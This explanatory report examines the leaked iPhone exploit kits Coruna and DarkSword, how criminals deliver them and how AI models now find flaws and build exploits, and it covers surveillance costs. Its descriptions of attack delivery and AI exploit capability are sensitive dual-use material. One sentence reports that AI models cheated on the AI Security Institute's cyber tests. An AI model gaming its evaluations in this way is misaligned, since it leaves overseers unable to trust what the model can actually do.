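Smalley reports that criminals used the exploit kit Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 Apple devices. That is a tiny share of the more than one billion iPhones in use, so the attacks may still not count as "widespread". But Apple also wrote that attackers used such exploit chains against "a very small number of specific individuals", which is no longer true.

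### Coruna

An exploit kit combines exploit chains with code that checks the visiting phone and picks the chain that fits. The Coruna kit had five full chains containing 23 exploits in total. They covered iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). Five of the exploits attacked the browser, each starting at the iOS version where the previous one stopped working. A collection like that probably takes years to build, because Apple's updates keep breaking the older parts.

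Google Threat Intelligence Group saw three groups use the kit in 2025. In February, a spyware vendor's customer used it in highly targeted operations. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment, but sent the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large set of fake finance websites. One site imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and showed a pop-up urging visitors to come back on an iPhone. Unlike the Russian group, the criminals didn't select their victims by location.

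The criminals used the same exploits as the spies, but then installed a program built for theft. It searched the phone owner's notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", read QR codes in saved pictures, and could load modules aimed at 18 cryptocurrency apps. The modules' log messages were in Chinese, and Google suspects that AI wrote some of the comments. The criminals once put the kit's debugging version online, which left every exploit and its internal name readable.

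Cryptocurrency also removed an obstacle to mass attacks. The thieves in Herley's account needed money mules to turn stolen bank logins into cash. Someone who copies a wallet's recovery phrase can move the coins out themselves, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Even if the criminals had paid $5 million for Coruna, the cost would have been about $119 for each of the 42,000 devices. They probably paid much less, because Apple had fixed the kit's newest browser flaw in January 2024, almost two years earlier.

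### The link to Peter Williams

Peter Williams sold stolen exploit components to the Russian broker Operation Zero. He had run Trenchant, the part of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. A US court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2026. Smalley reports that the Coruna kit was stolen from a defence contractor and is directly tied to Williams's actions, but doesn't say who established the link. In March, Google Threat Intelligence Group had said it was "unclear" how the kit passed between its users.

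Some details of the code are consistent with it having come from a Western contractor. The developers wrote extensive comments in native English. Two of the exploits also use flaws that the attackers behind Operation Triangulation had used. This second clue is weak, because another skilled team could have written its own exploits once the flaws were public.

Williams's thefts can't easily explain both where Coruna's exploits came from and how the kit spread. He sold eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits, so unless some components contained several exploits, the rest came from somewhere else. A sale to a Russian broker would explain how a Russian espionage group got the kit, but a spyware vendor's customer was using it months before Google saw the Russian group do so. Someone also had to pass it to the criminals in China. Google thinks the pattern suggests an active market for "second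 hand" zero-day exploits, which would explain how the kit changed hands but not who passed it on.

### DarkSword

Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google disclosed a second kit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes six flaws that together gave attackers full control of iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Attackers used three of them as zero-days. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by iOS 26.3. The table shows the campaigns Google described.

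| First seen | Who used DarkSword | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | A group Google tracks but has not publicly identified | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat page |
| Late November 2025 | A user linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor | People in Turkey |
| December 2025 | The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Visitors to Ukrainian websites |
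| January 2026 | A different PARS Defense customer | People in Malaysia |

All these attackers loaded the exploits with nearly the same code, so Google concludes that they started from a package supplied by DarkSword's developers and adapted it. Some of them seem to have understood it poorly. The group in Saudi Arabia used a version that could send a phone the wrong exploit for its software. A comment in the Russian group's code suggests that its author didn't know whether one of the settings was still needed. PARS Defense was more careful and encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone. Attackers who could not have built an exploit chain were able to run one, and a criminal needs only to run one.

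DarkSword leaked publicly in March 2026, the same month as Google's report, after which attackers no longer had to buy it. It was also easy to adapt because its developers had written every stage in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which anyone can open and edit as text.

New variants followed. *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* (Mendes, 2026) reports that iVerify described one called P7 on 8 October. The iPhone owner from the first section, who was attacked through an Instagram ad, was also targeted with a second variant. Parker writes that a different group later attacked the same person through a link, again apparently to steal cryptocurrency. This is only one case, but two unrelated groups targeted the same ordinary user with versions of the same kit.

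### How a tool gets out

Resale is the simplest route, because a vendor or broker that has sold an exploit still has the code. While the flaw is secret, selling to criminals would be foolish, since careless use would reveal the flaw and make the exploit useless to every other customer. Once the phone's maker has fixed the flaw, the seller has less to protect but can still sell the exploit as an "n-day", which works on phones that have not been updated. A fix can therefore make an exploit easier for criminals to get, even as it reduces the number of phones they can attack.

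Besides the exploits, an employee may be able to copy the original code, instructions and tests, which together make a product someone else can maintain. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO Group employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. Security checks reduce the risk of theft by staff, including senior managers such as Williams, but can't remove it, because the people who build exploits need access to them.

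Every attack also gives the target a copy of the exploit, and a defender or rival service that records the attack can take the exploit apart and reuse it. In 2024 Google reported that suspected Russian government hackers had attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites with exploits identical or strikingly similar to ones that NSO and Intellexa had used earlier. Google didn't know how the hackers had obtained the exploits, which they may have bought. A well-protected exploit chain is hard to capture, as Kaspersky's months of work on Triangulation showed, but an attack planted on a popular website gives outsiders many more chances to capture it.

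Leaks make a tool available to everyone at once. In the best-known case, which involved computers, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools in April 2017. The following month, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread to more than 200,000 computers, although Microsoft had released a fix in March. Criminals can also leak tools through carelessness. *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report* (Lake, 2026) describes finding the DarkSword and Coruna kits in an open directory, a folder on a web server whose contents anyone can list and download.

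Whoever acquires a tool by any of these routes may learn techniques from it as well as get working code. Google warned in its Coruna report that several groups had acquired advanced techniques they could combine with newly found flaws. The groups keep those techniques even after the old flaws are fixed. Leaked code can also serve as material for AI.

### What criminals built around the kits

A criminal with a free exploit kit still has to direct vulnerable phones to it. Online advertising now lets attackers reach many phones, much as bulk email let phishers reach many people, and attackers can pay to show an ad only on phones that the kit can compromise.

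Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a criminal operation that specialised in advertising and wrote none of its own exploit kits. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, they tied more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, whose ads targeted people in more than 47 countries. Tapping an ad opened a page that checked the iPhone's software version and chose a matching kit. The operators' server recorded which ad campaign had led to each stolen wallet.

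The operators' code also refers to two other kits, SilkPath and GhostWave. According to a comment, SilkPath fills the gap after Coruna, and GhostWave is meant for phones that already have the fixes for DarkSword. If GhostWave works, criminals have more than the two known kits, and an up-to-date iPhone on iOS 18 may be at risk. But the code that Roshan and Stein recovered lacked SilkPath's loader and the file GhostWave would need for iOS 26.3, so it doesn't prove that either kit works as intended.

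Other criminals trade in website visits, which a buyer can use to deliver a phone exploit. Parker describes an expired web address that once belonged to a shopping analytics service. A new owner registered it in September 2026, and online shops that had forgotten to remove the old tracking code began loading whatever the new owner put there. Brokers sold the shoppers' visits to an investment scam, an online casino and a fake cryptocurrency trading site. The trading site served DarkSword to vulnerable iPhones.

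Some campaigns reached very large audiences. On 16 November 2026 an attacker altered scripts from Optimizely, a company whose software tests changes to web pages. At least 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC, load these scripts. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) says the code could capture card details and replace cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own. On iPhones it was also set up to load an exploit kit. The attack lasted most of a day, but the company that analysed it reported no iPhones taken over.

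ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026) covers an even larger set of websites, which had been sending iPhones to Coruna or DarkSword since 10 November. The criminals recorded whether the exploits had crashed the browser, which is a small version of the testing intelligence services do in laboratories. They sent nothing to phones running iOS 26. A vulnerable phone might have encountered the kits on any of these sites, but the number of sites doesn't measure how many phones the criminals infected.

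### How many people have been infected?

The most widely quoted figures are iVerify's rates from November 2026, given earlier, of 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans and 0.7 in companies. According to Smalley, criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of the detections, and commercial spyware such as Pegasus accounted for the rest.

The consumer rate doesn't show what share of all iPhones are infected. It comes from people who chose to scan their phones with a company that sells protection, and it counts scans rather than phones, so one phone may be counted many times. It therefore can't be applied to a billion iPhones to conclude that more than a million are infected.

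The reported infection rates are so low that if one scan in 2,000 gave a false alarm, nearly half of the reported consumer infections would be false. But the scans may also have missed real infections whose traces the attackers had erased.

The new rate is just as hard to compare with earlier years. In December 2024 iVerify reported Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices scanned, more than twice the new rate of 1.07. But many of the people who scanned their phones then were prominent and had reason to suspect spyware, and iVerify was counting only Pegasus. The fall therefore doesn't show that phones have become safer.

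The number of ordinary consumers using the free checks quadrupled in 2026. iVerify's researchers expected the infection rate to fall as a result, but Starks (2026) reports in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* that it held "relatively steady". If the new users' phones had all been clean, the rate should have dropped sharply. The fact that it held steady is better evidence than the rate itself that criminals are reaching ordinary users, though the data still come from people who chose to scan.

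The 75% figure has two further problems. Leaked kits are easier to recognise than spyware nobody has captured, so iVerify probably misses a larger share of state attacks than of criminal ones. It can also be hard to tell who is using a kit. The suspected Russian espionage group used DarkSword to install a program that collected cryptocurrency wallet data along with messages and location history, so collecting wallet data doesn't prove that an attacker is a criminal.

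iVerify also points to ordinary people who received Apple's threat notifications, including a limousine driver in Australia and the children of a bus driver in Ottawa. Those warnings concern commercial spyware, not the leaked kits. A driver might have been attacked because of a passenger, or because someone had the wrong number. These cases show that an ordinary job doesn't rule out a state-grade attack, but they say little about crime.

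Evidence from companies other than iVerify also shows that criminals now attack ordinary iPhone owners with these kits. Google recovered Coruna from criminal websites, and several other companies found the kits in advertising and on hacked pages. It is still unknown how many people have lost money. The most concrete count is the 42,000 devices linked to the fake Chinese finance websites, which covers only one campaign using one of the kits.

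### Can governments keep the tools scarce?

Governments have tried to limit the spyware trade by punishing sellers, controlling exports and agreeing on rules for buyers. These measures work best on companies that want to stay in business openly, and do little about code that criminals already have.

The United States has used sanctions most. In November 2021 its Commerce Department restricted American companies from supplying NSO Group and Candiru. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa and its founder in March 2024, and on Operation Zero in February 2026. But US policy has not tightened consistently. In 2025 the US immigration agency ICE revived a contract with Paragon, the maker of Graphite, and that December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

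Sanctions can make it harder for a vendor to get investment, equipment and customers, but the listed companies have survived. Attackers used Candiru's spyware on Al Jazeera's devices in 2024 and 2025, at least two years after the US listed the company. Researchers saw activity linked to Intellexa's Predator fall after the 2024 sanctions, but new servers appeared within months. The sanctions may not have caused the fall, because investigators had exposed Predator's network at around the same time. Operation Zero operates from Russia, where US sanctions have little direct force.

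Export rules require a company to get a licence before it sells certain tools abroad. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate these rules, agreed to cover systems for running intrusion software. Each government still decides which sales to allow, and may approve a sale to an ally that later misuses the product. The rules are also hard to apply to a file someone copies and sends abroad in secret. The threat of prison didn't stop Williams from breaking the law, though it may have stopped others.

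Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get governments to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 countries backed a voluntary code of practice for states, and by autumn 2026 the participants were nearing final negotiations on guidelines for using the tools, according to Starks. Neither Russia nor China has joined. Voluntary rules might still help if large buyers refused to deal with vendors that sell to abusive governments, because those vendors would lose some of the customers who pay for their exploits, though a vendor with enough other customers could ignore the rules.

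WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group led to a court order that, unlike a voluntary commitment, legally binds the vendor. WhatsApp sued in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. A US judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed.

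The reduced damages are less than the price of the $5 million exploit chain in the earlier example, so the ban matters more than the money. But the ban protects only WhatsApp's users and binds only NSO, so customers of other vendors can still attack WhatsApp, as Paragon's did with Graphite. A pending lawsuit may also do little to deter a vendor, since NSO kept using a method of attack through WhatsApp after WhatsApp had sued it.

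No public measurement shows that sanctions and lawsuits have reduced the use of spyware. Recorded Future (2026) observed rising use in 2025, though the market might have grown even faster without these measures. New suppliers also keep appearing. Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (30 November 2026) described Android and iPhone spyware that it linked to Robco, a previously unknown Italian vendor. The iPhone version was still available in Apple's App Store when the researchers found it.

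Companies can do more about the leaked kits by making them useless. On the day of the UltraMob report, WhatsApp announced that it would log out users whose iPhones showed signs of compromise and make them update before signing back in. Over the following weeks, it would require the same update from everyone running a vulnerable version of iOS. WhatsApp didn't name the threat, but Coruna and DarkSword are the likely reason, according to The Hacker News. A user who has ignored Apple's reminders for a year may pay more attention when their messages stop working. Anyone whose iPhone is too old to run a secure version of iOS will have to replace it or stop using WhatsApp on it.

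## How much of the work of building a phone exploit can AI do?

The leaked kits stop working as people update their phones, so criminals will eventually need new exploits. Until recently, only a few specialist teams could supply them. AI can now do much of such a team's work on browsers, computers and servers. Researchers using AI have also broken into parts of current phones, but as of early December 2026 no one had publicly shown an AI-built exploit chain that takes full remote control of an up-to-date phone.

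The most detailed evidence is about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. Newer models have since done more, so Mythos Preview's failures in April are weak evidence of what AI can't do now.

### Finding flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program and asking it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Working mostly without further help, it found thousands of flaws that it rated as high or critical severity. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a fairer price is the total for all thousand runs on OpenBSD, which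 was under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

Many important parts of iOS are closed source, unlike OpenBSD, whose code anyone can read. This slows AI down less than one might expect. Mythos Preview could reconstruct a plausible version of the source code from a finished program and then search it for flaws. Carlini and colleagues used this ability on closed-source browsers and operating systems, and found firmware flaws that let them take full control of smartphones. They didn't name the phones or say whether an attacker would need to have the phone in hand.

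*Investigadores descubren 35 vulnerabilidades en iPhone y Mac utilizando GPT-6 Cyber* (Vazquez, 2026) reports that researchers found 35 flaws in Apple products with a security model that OpenAI released on 5 November. The flaws affect almost everything Apple makes, from the iPhone to the Vision Pro headset. AI's contribution to phone exploits is therefore clearest at the stage of finding flaws, although a count of flaws doesn't show how many would help someone take over an iPhone.

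### Judging which flaws are useful

Many flaws only crash a program and give the attacker no control over it. A specialist who can tell which flaws are worth pursuing saves weeks of work. Mythos Preview seems to be good at this. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating 89% of the time. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known memory flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Nobody reported how many of the 60 it rejected were also exploitable.

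Sometimes the only way to judge a flaw is to try to exploit it. With no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another server operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of the server. A person reading the code might have dismissed the flaw because a standard defence should have blocked the attack, but the defence didn't cover that part of the code.

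Memory flaws suit AI because an automatic tool can confirm them. A logic flaw, such as a login page that can be skipped, causes no crash for a tool to detect. Mythos Preview found many logic flaws too, but people had more trouble confirming its reports of them. This difficulty could matter more on phones in future, because memory tagging gives attackers a reason to look for flaws that don't involve memory.

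### Writing the exploit

Mythos Preview improved most at turning flaws into working exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests and also concluded that the model was a major advance in this area. The table compares Mythos Preview with an earlier Anthropic model, using results from Carlini and colleagues and from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

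| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs taken over completely, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: exploits that took over Chrome's JavaScript engine, from 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |

The Firefox exploits had to take over only the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, so the model did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. ExploitGym, a test from academic researchers, gave the model two hours per flaw and switched off some mitigations. It counted a success only if the model used the flaw it was told to use. Mythos Preview broke in another 69 times through a different flaw, and a real attacker would count those as successes too.

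According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% (157 successes) for Mythos Preview, though the two companies may have used different time limits and settings.

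According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), the 948 exploits were for privilege escalation. Such exploits give more control to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A chain of exploits against a phone needs a similar step after the attacker gets in. Android uses the Linux kernel, so these results are more relevant to Android than to the iPhone. However, an Android app can usually reach less of the kernel than a program on an ordinary Linux computer can.

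OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OffSeq's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find zero-days* (2026), a model earns this rating if it can find and exploit zero-days in well-defended real systems without human help. An up-to-date phone is such a system, but the rating doesn't mean the model has broken into one. Two more general-purpose models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out later in November, so the figures for GPT-6 Cyber may already understate what AI can do.

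### How much expertise does the user need?

Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine. They left it working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. So, at least for some software, a person who couldn't write an exploit could get one by asking.

This evidence is anecdotal because Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how often they failed or which programs they chose. The engineers worked at an AI company, used the model without the limits a customer might face, and could ask experienced colleagues for help. A criminal with no technical background would probably get less from the same model.

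Mythos Preview wrote one complicated Linux exploit in half a day for less than $1,000 in usage charges, which almost any criminal group could afford. The model started from a public report of the flaw, so this figure doesn't include the cost of finding it.

### Getting past mitigations

In April, mitigations still stopped Mythos Preview in some of the hardest cases. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand searches it couldn't exploit any of them remotely. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

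The earlier model had not managed any remote attack on Linux, but a newer internal model built one about six months later. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes five attacks that the newer model built, one of which takes full control of a Linux server over the network without a login. That attack works only on servers that use a particular networking feature.

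Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that put up a hard barrier from those that only make an attacker's work tedious. They expect the second group to lose much of its value, because a model can get through tedious work quickly and run many attempts at once. Some of the cost of a phone exploit comes from such work. If they are right, a defence that used to add three months of a specialist's time might add only a few days of computing.

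### The Calif exploit on a Mac

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which uses tags to catch memory errors, is among the hardest protections to get past on any consumer device. Apple also built it into the M5 chip in its newer Macs. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to take over the kernel of a Mac with this protection switched on.

Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined Calif two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit that combined two vulnerabilities and several techniques. Calif delivered its report to Apple by hand and held back the 55 pages of technical detail until Apple had a fix.

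Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the rest of the work. According to Calif, it found them quickly because they belonged to known types. Getting past the new protection was harder for the model to do alone, and Calif says human expertise came in here. The people therefore contributed most where there was the least earlier work to learn from. Calif has not said how long the three would have taken without AI, so the six days are good evidence of what experts can do with a model, but not of how much time it saved them.

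Calif's result shows that a small team with the right flaws can beat the protection within a week. It doesn't contradict Apple's own tests, because Apple was trying to repair old exploit chains written for iPhones, while Calif started with new flaws on a Mac.

The exploit was also a local attack, meaning the attacker already had to be able to run programs on the Mac from an ordinary user account. A remote attack on an iPhone would need the earlier steps of an exploit chain too, including an escape from the sandbox. iPhones and Macs share much of their kernel, so a similar flaw might be useful on both, but Calif demonstrated this exploit only on a Mac.

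### Joining exploits into a chain

Mythos Preview could combine flaws without help. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples in which it combined two, three or four Linux flaws to take full control of a machine. It also found and combined flaws in several browsers. In one case, the researchers worked with the model to add a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit. The resulting web page gave the attacker access to the kernel of any visitor's device. A phone exploit chain follows the same sequence, though the researchers didn't name the browser or the operating system.

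By October, Anthropic's newer internal model had built an exploit for Chrome on a Mac that chained four flaws to run code outside the sandbox as soon as a page loaded. The company says the model needed initial prompting and "little human involvement". The Hacker News notes that Anthropic didn't break down what a person did at each step, so it is hard to tell whether the model worked alone or an expert steered it at a few important moments.

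XBOW's account of its Chrome chain for Windows is clearer about who did what. AI agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploits. The researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the prize-winning chain with the agents, estimated that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. It took him six days and about $40,000 in AI charges.

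The Hacker News reports that those six days followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete Chrome chain took two months. It is fairer to compare those two months with the old six to nine, which is still a large saving. The $40,000 also excludes Dolan-Gavitt's salary and what the company had already learned, so a newcomer with the same budget probably couldn't have repeated the result.

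### Making it reliable and keeping it working

A spy may get only one attempt, so reliability matters more than it does in a demonstration, where an exploit that works half the time may be good enough. Cheng and colleagues describe a Chrome flaw for which the public exploits worked only by chance. The AI model Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers behind ExploitBench, had discussed the approach it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

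This is one impressive case on one program. To be reliable on phones, an exploit must also work across many models, chips and software versions, and the clearest recent success at that came from a person, Lukas Maar of Calif. He spent a few weeks looking for a way for an ordinary Android app to take full control of as many phones as possible. He targeted code that phone makers add to Android and reuse across models, and his exploits worked on five recent phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and OnePlus. Calif's post doesn't mention AI. Because Maar chose shared code, he didn't have to rewrite the exploit for each model. Choosing targets was also one of the jobs that XBOW's researchers kept for themselves.

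There is much less evidence about maintenance. The nearest example comes from XBOW, which learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws in its chain. The team had built the chain from replaceable parts and had backups ready, so it swapped in another flaw. No public test seems to have measured whether AI can keep a phone chain working through a year of updates, although Ellis argued that on the best-defended phones this upkeep eventually costs more than discovery and development.

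### The AI Security Institute's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can carry out long attacks from start to finish. In its simpler exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

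The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching it.

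Both results were soon out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

The institute also tracks the length of the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted, and the institute couldn't yet say whether they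 were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

These tests are easier than real attacks in some respects. No defenders were watching the simulated networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute also found in July that models had cheated in all its tests of cyber capability, so some successes may not reflect the skill being tested. The tests involved networks, not phones. They are relevant to phones mainly because they show that models can keep working through dozens of steps that depend on one another, as building an exploit chain requires.

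### Bugs are not exploits

In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks* (May 2026), Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki of iVerify argued that AI had made flaws in iOS much easier to find but not yet easier to exploit. An iPhone exploit depends on private techniques for escaping the sandbox and controlling the kernel, and a model trained on public material would have had few examples of them to learn from.

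They then argued that the leaks of Coruna and DarkSword might remove this obstacle. The kits contain techniques that companies had guarded for years, and anyone can now give the code to a model or include it in training data. A model might then apply these techniques to new flaws.

The first half of the argument has only partly held up. On Linux and in browsers, AI now turns a large share of known flaws into working exploits, so getting from a bug to an exploit is much easier there than it was at the start of 2026. These systems are open source, and people have written about attacking them for decades. The Calif case fits the argument better, because the model found the bugs quickly but needed experts' help to get past a defence less than a year old.

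Nobody has publicly tested how much the leaked kits help researchers who use AI to exploit a new iOS flaw. A direct test would give one group of researchers a model and the kits, give another the same model alone, and compare how far each got. The benefit probably also depends on the phone. According to Calif, Apple's research found that Memory Integrity Enforcement disrupts both leaked kits. Their techniques should therefore help most against iPhones older than the iPhone 17, which most iPhone owners still had in 2026.

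So far, criminals seem to be reusing the leaked code more than inventing new attacks. Roshan and Stein traced the kits in the MoldyRoost advertising campaign to the Coruna and DarkSword families. GhostWave, if it works, would contain newer exploits, but there is no public evidence that AI helped build it.

### Has anyone used AI to break into a current phone?

Researchers have used AI to build at least three attacks on phones that go beyond finding a flaw. The first two in the table came from Anthropic's internal model. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes the third.

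| Phone | What the attack could do | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, through Safari | Read data from other websites where the owner was signed in, such as email or a bank | The owner visits a malicious page |
| Android phone | Copy photos and other data while the phone was locked | The phone in hand and a USB connection |
| iPhone 17e and Pixel 10a | Take over the owner's WeChat account | The attacker is on the owner's WeChat friend list |

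The WeChat attack is the closest to what spyware vendors sell. WeChat is a messaging and payment app that almost everyone in China uses. The attacker calls the victim and takes control of the account within seconds, even if nobody answers. The attack can then call the victim's friends and spread to their phones. Calif says that AI found the bug in July, and that its team needed about two days to write the first exploit and another week to turn it into a worm, which spreads by itself. It says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months.

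Calif says AI did most of the work, while people decided what to target and how to test it safely. But the exploit gives an attacker control of only WeChat. To control the whole phone, an attacker would have to exploit other flaws too, which Calif says it has found and reported but has not published. The iPhone 17e is from the generation with memory tagging, but Calif doesn't say whether WeChat's developers had turned tagging on for their app, so we can't tell from this attack whether AI helped anyone get past that defence on a phone.

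According to TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, Tencent, which owns WeChat, confirmed and fixed the flaw, and nobody has reported a real attack that used it. Control of a messaging account may be enough to harm an ordinary user, because a criminal could read private conversations and ask the victim's friends for money without compromising the kernel.

If genuine, Calif's November video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode would be a more serious case. Without technical details, though, it is unclear how much AI contributed.

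The evidence of criminals using AI is weaker. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) shows that criminals have probably begun to use it for exploits, but it describes a single exploit, and a phone chain needs several. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) mentions evidence of AI-assisted design in DarkSword. Attackers were using that kit by November 2025, when public models were still poor at writing exploits, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI may have helped write some of the surrounding code, much as Google suspects it wrote comments in the programs that criminals installed with Coruna.

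Public evidence would probably miss the most capable users of AI. An intelligence service that built an iPhone exploit chain with AI would keep it secret, and an investigator who caught it might find nothing in the code to show that AI had been used. Criminals are more likely to be caught because they attack so many people, but they may not have tried very hard to build chains with AI yet. They have little reason to spend money on a new chain, even a cheap one, while the free leaked kits still work on enough phones.

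## How does AI change the labour of surveillance?

An exploit chain gets an attacker into a phone, but somebody still has to choose the target, operate the spyware and read the stolen data. In the model of per-target cost, this work is c, the labour cost, which the examples mostly left out. The need for this work has protected people of little interest to a state, because a service with few analysts can't assign them to everyone whose phone it could open. AI is now taking over parts of the work, though there is better evidence for AI choosing targets and writing messages than for AI reading stolen data.

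### The work around an exploit

Before an attack, analysts have to find out which phone number and accounts belong to the target. They may also need to know which phone the target uses, so they can pick an exploit that works on it. If the attack requires the target to tap a link, someone has to write a message that this particular person will believe. That can take days of friendly conversation in the target's language.

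Once the implant is running, an operator decides when to record, which files to copy and when to leave it inactive. Someone then has to translate and read what it collects. Private messages are full of nicknames, jokes and references to earlier conversations, so a translator who doesn't know the people involved can easily misunderstand them. An analyst also has to pick out the few messages worth reporting. This work is ongoing because there are new messages every day.

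Schneier on Security's *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* argues that a government can almost certainly get the data of a prominent person it targets by name, but that even the NSA can do this to only so many people. Most people are too low a priority. The essay adds that they could lose this protection without any new technology. If a government assigned an official to each apartment building, that official would find it worthwhile to read every resident's email and chats. The protection therefore depends on a shortage of readers, which a government can make up far more cheaply with AI than by hiring officials.

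### What following someone used to cost

In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, Justice Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance took so many people that police rarely attempted it.

Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that an FBI agent cost $50 an hour, including benefits, and that following a car without being noticed took five agents in five cars.

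| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Two agents in one car, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest mobile operator | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper saved some money, but agents still had to follow it by car. With GPS, they only had to install and remove the device, which made tracking 770 times cheaper than using five cars. Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary.

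Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing what the police collected. This may not matter much for locations, because an agent can see a month of someone's movements on a map. But a year of someone's messages takes days to read, and a person still had to read them in 2014, even though collection had become thousands of times cheaper.

### A year of one person's messages

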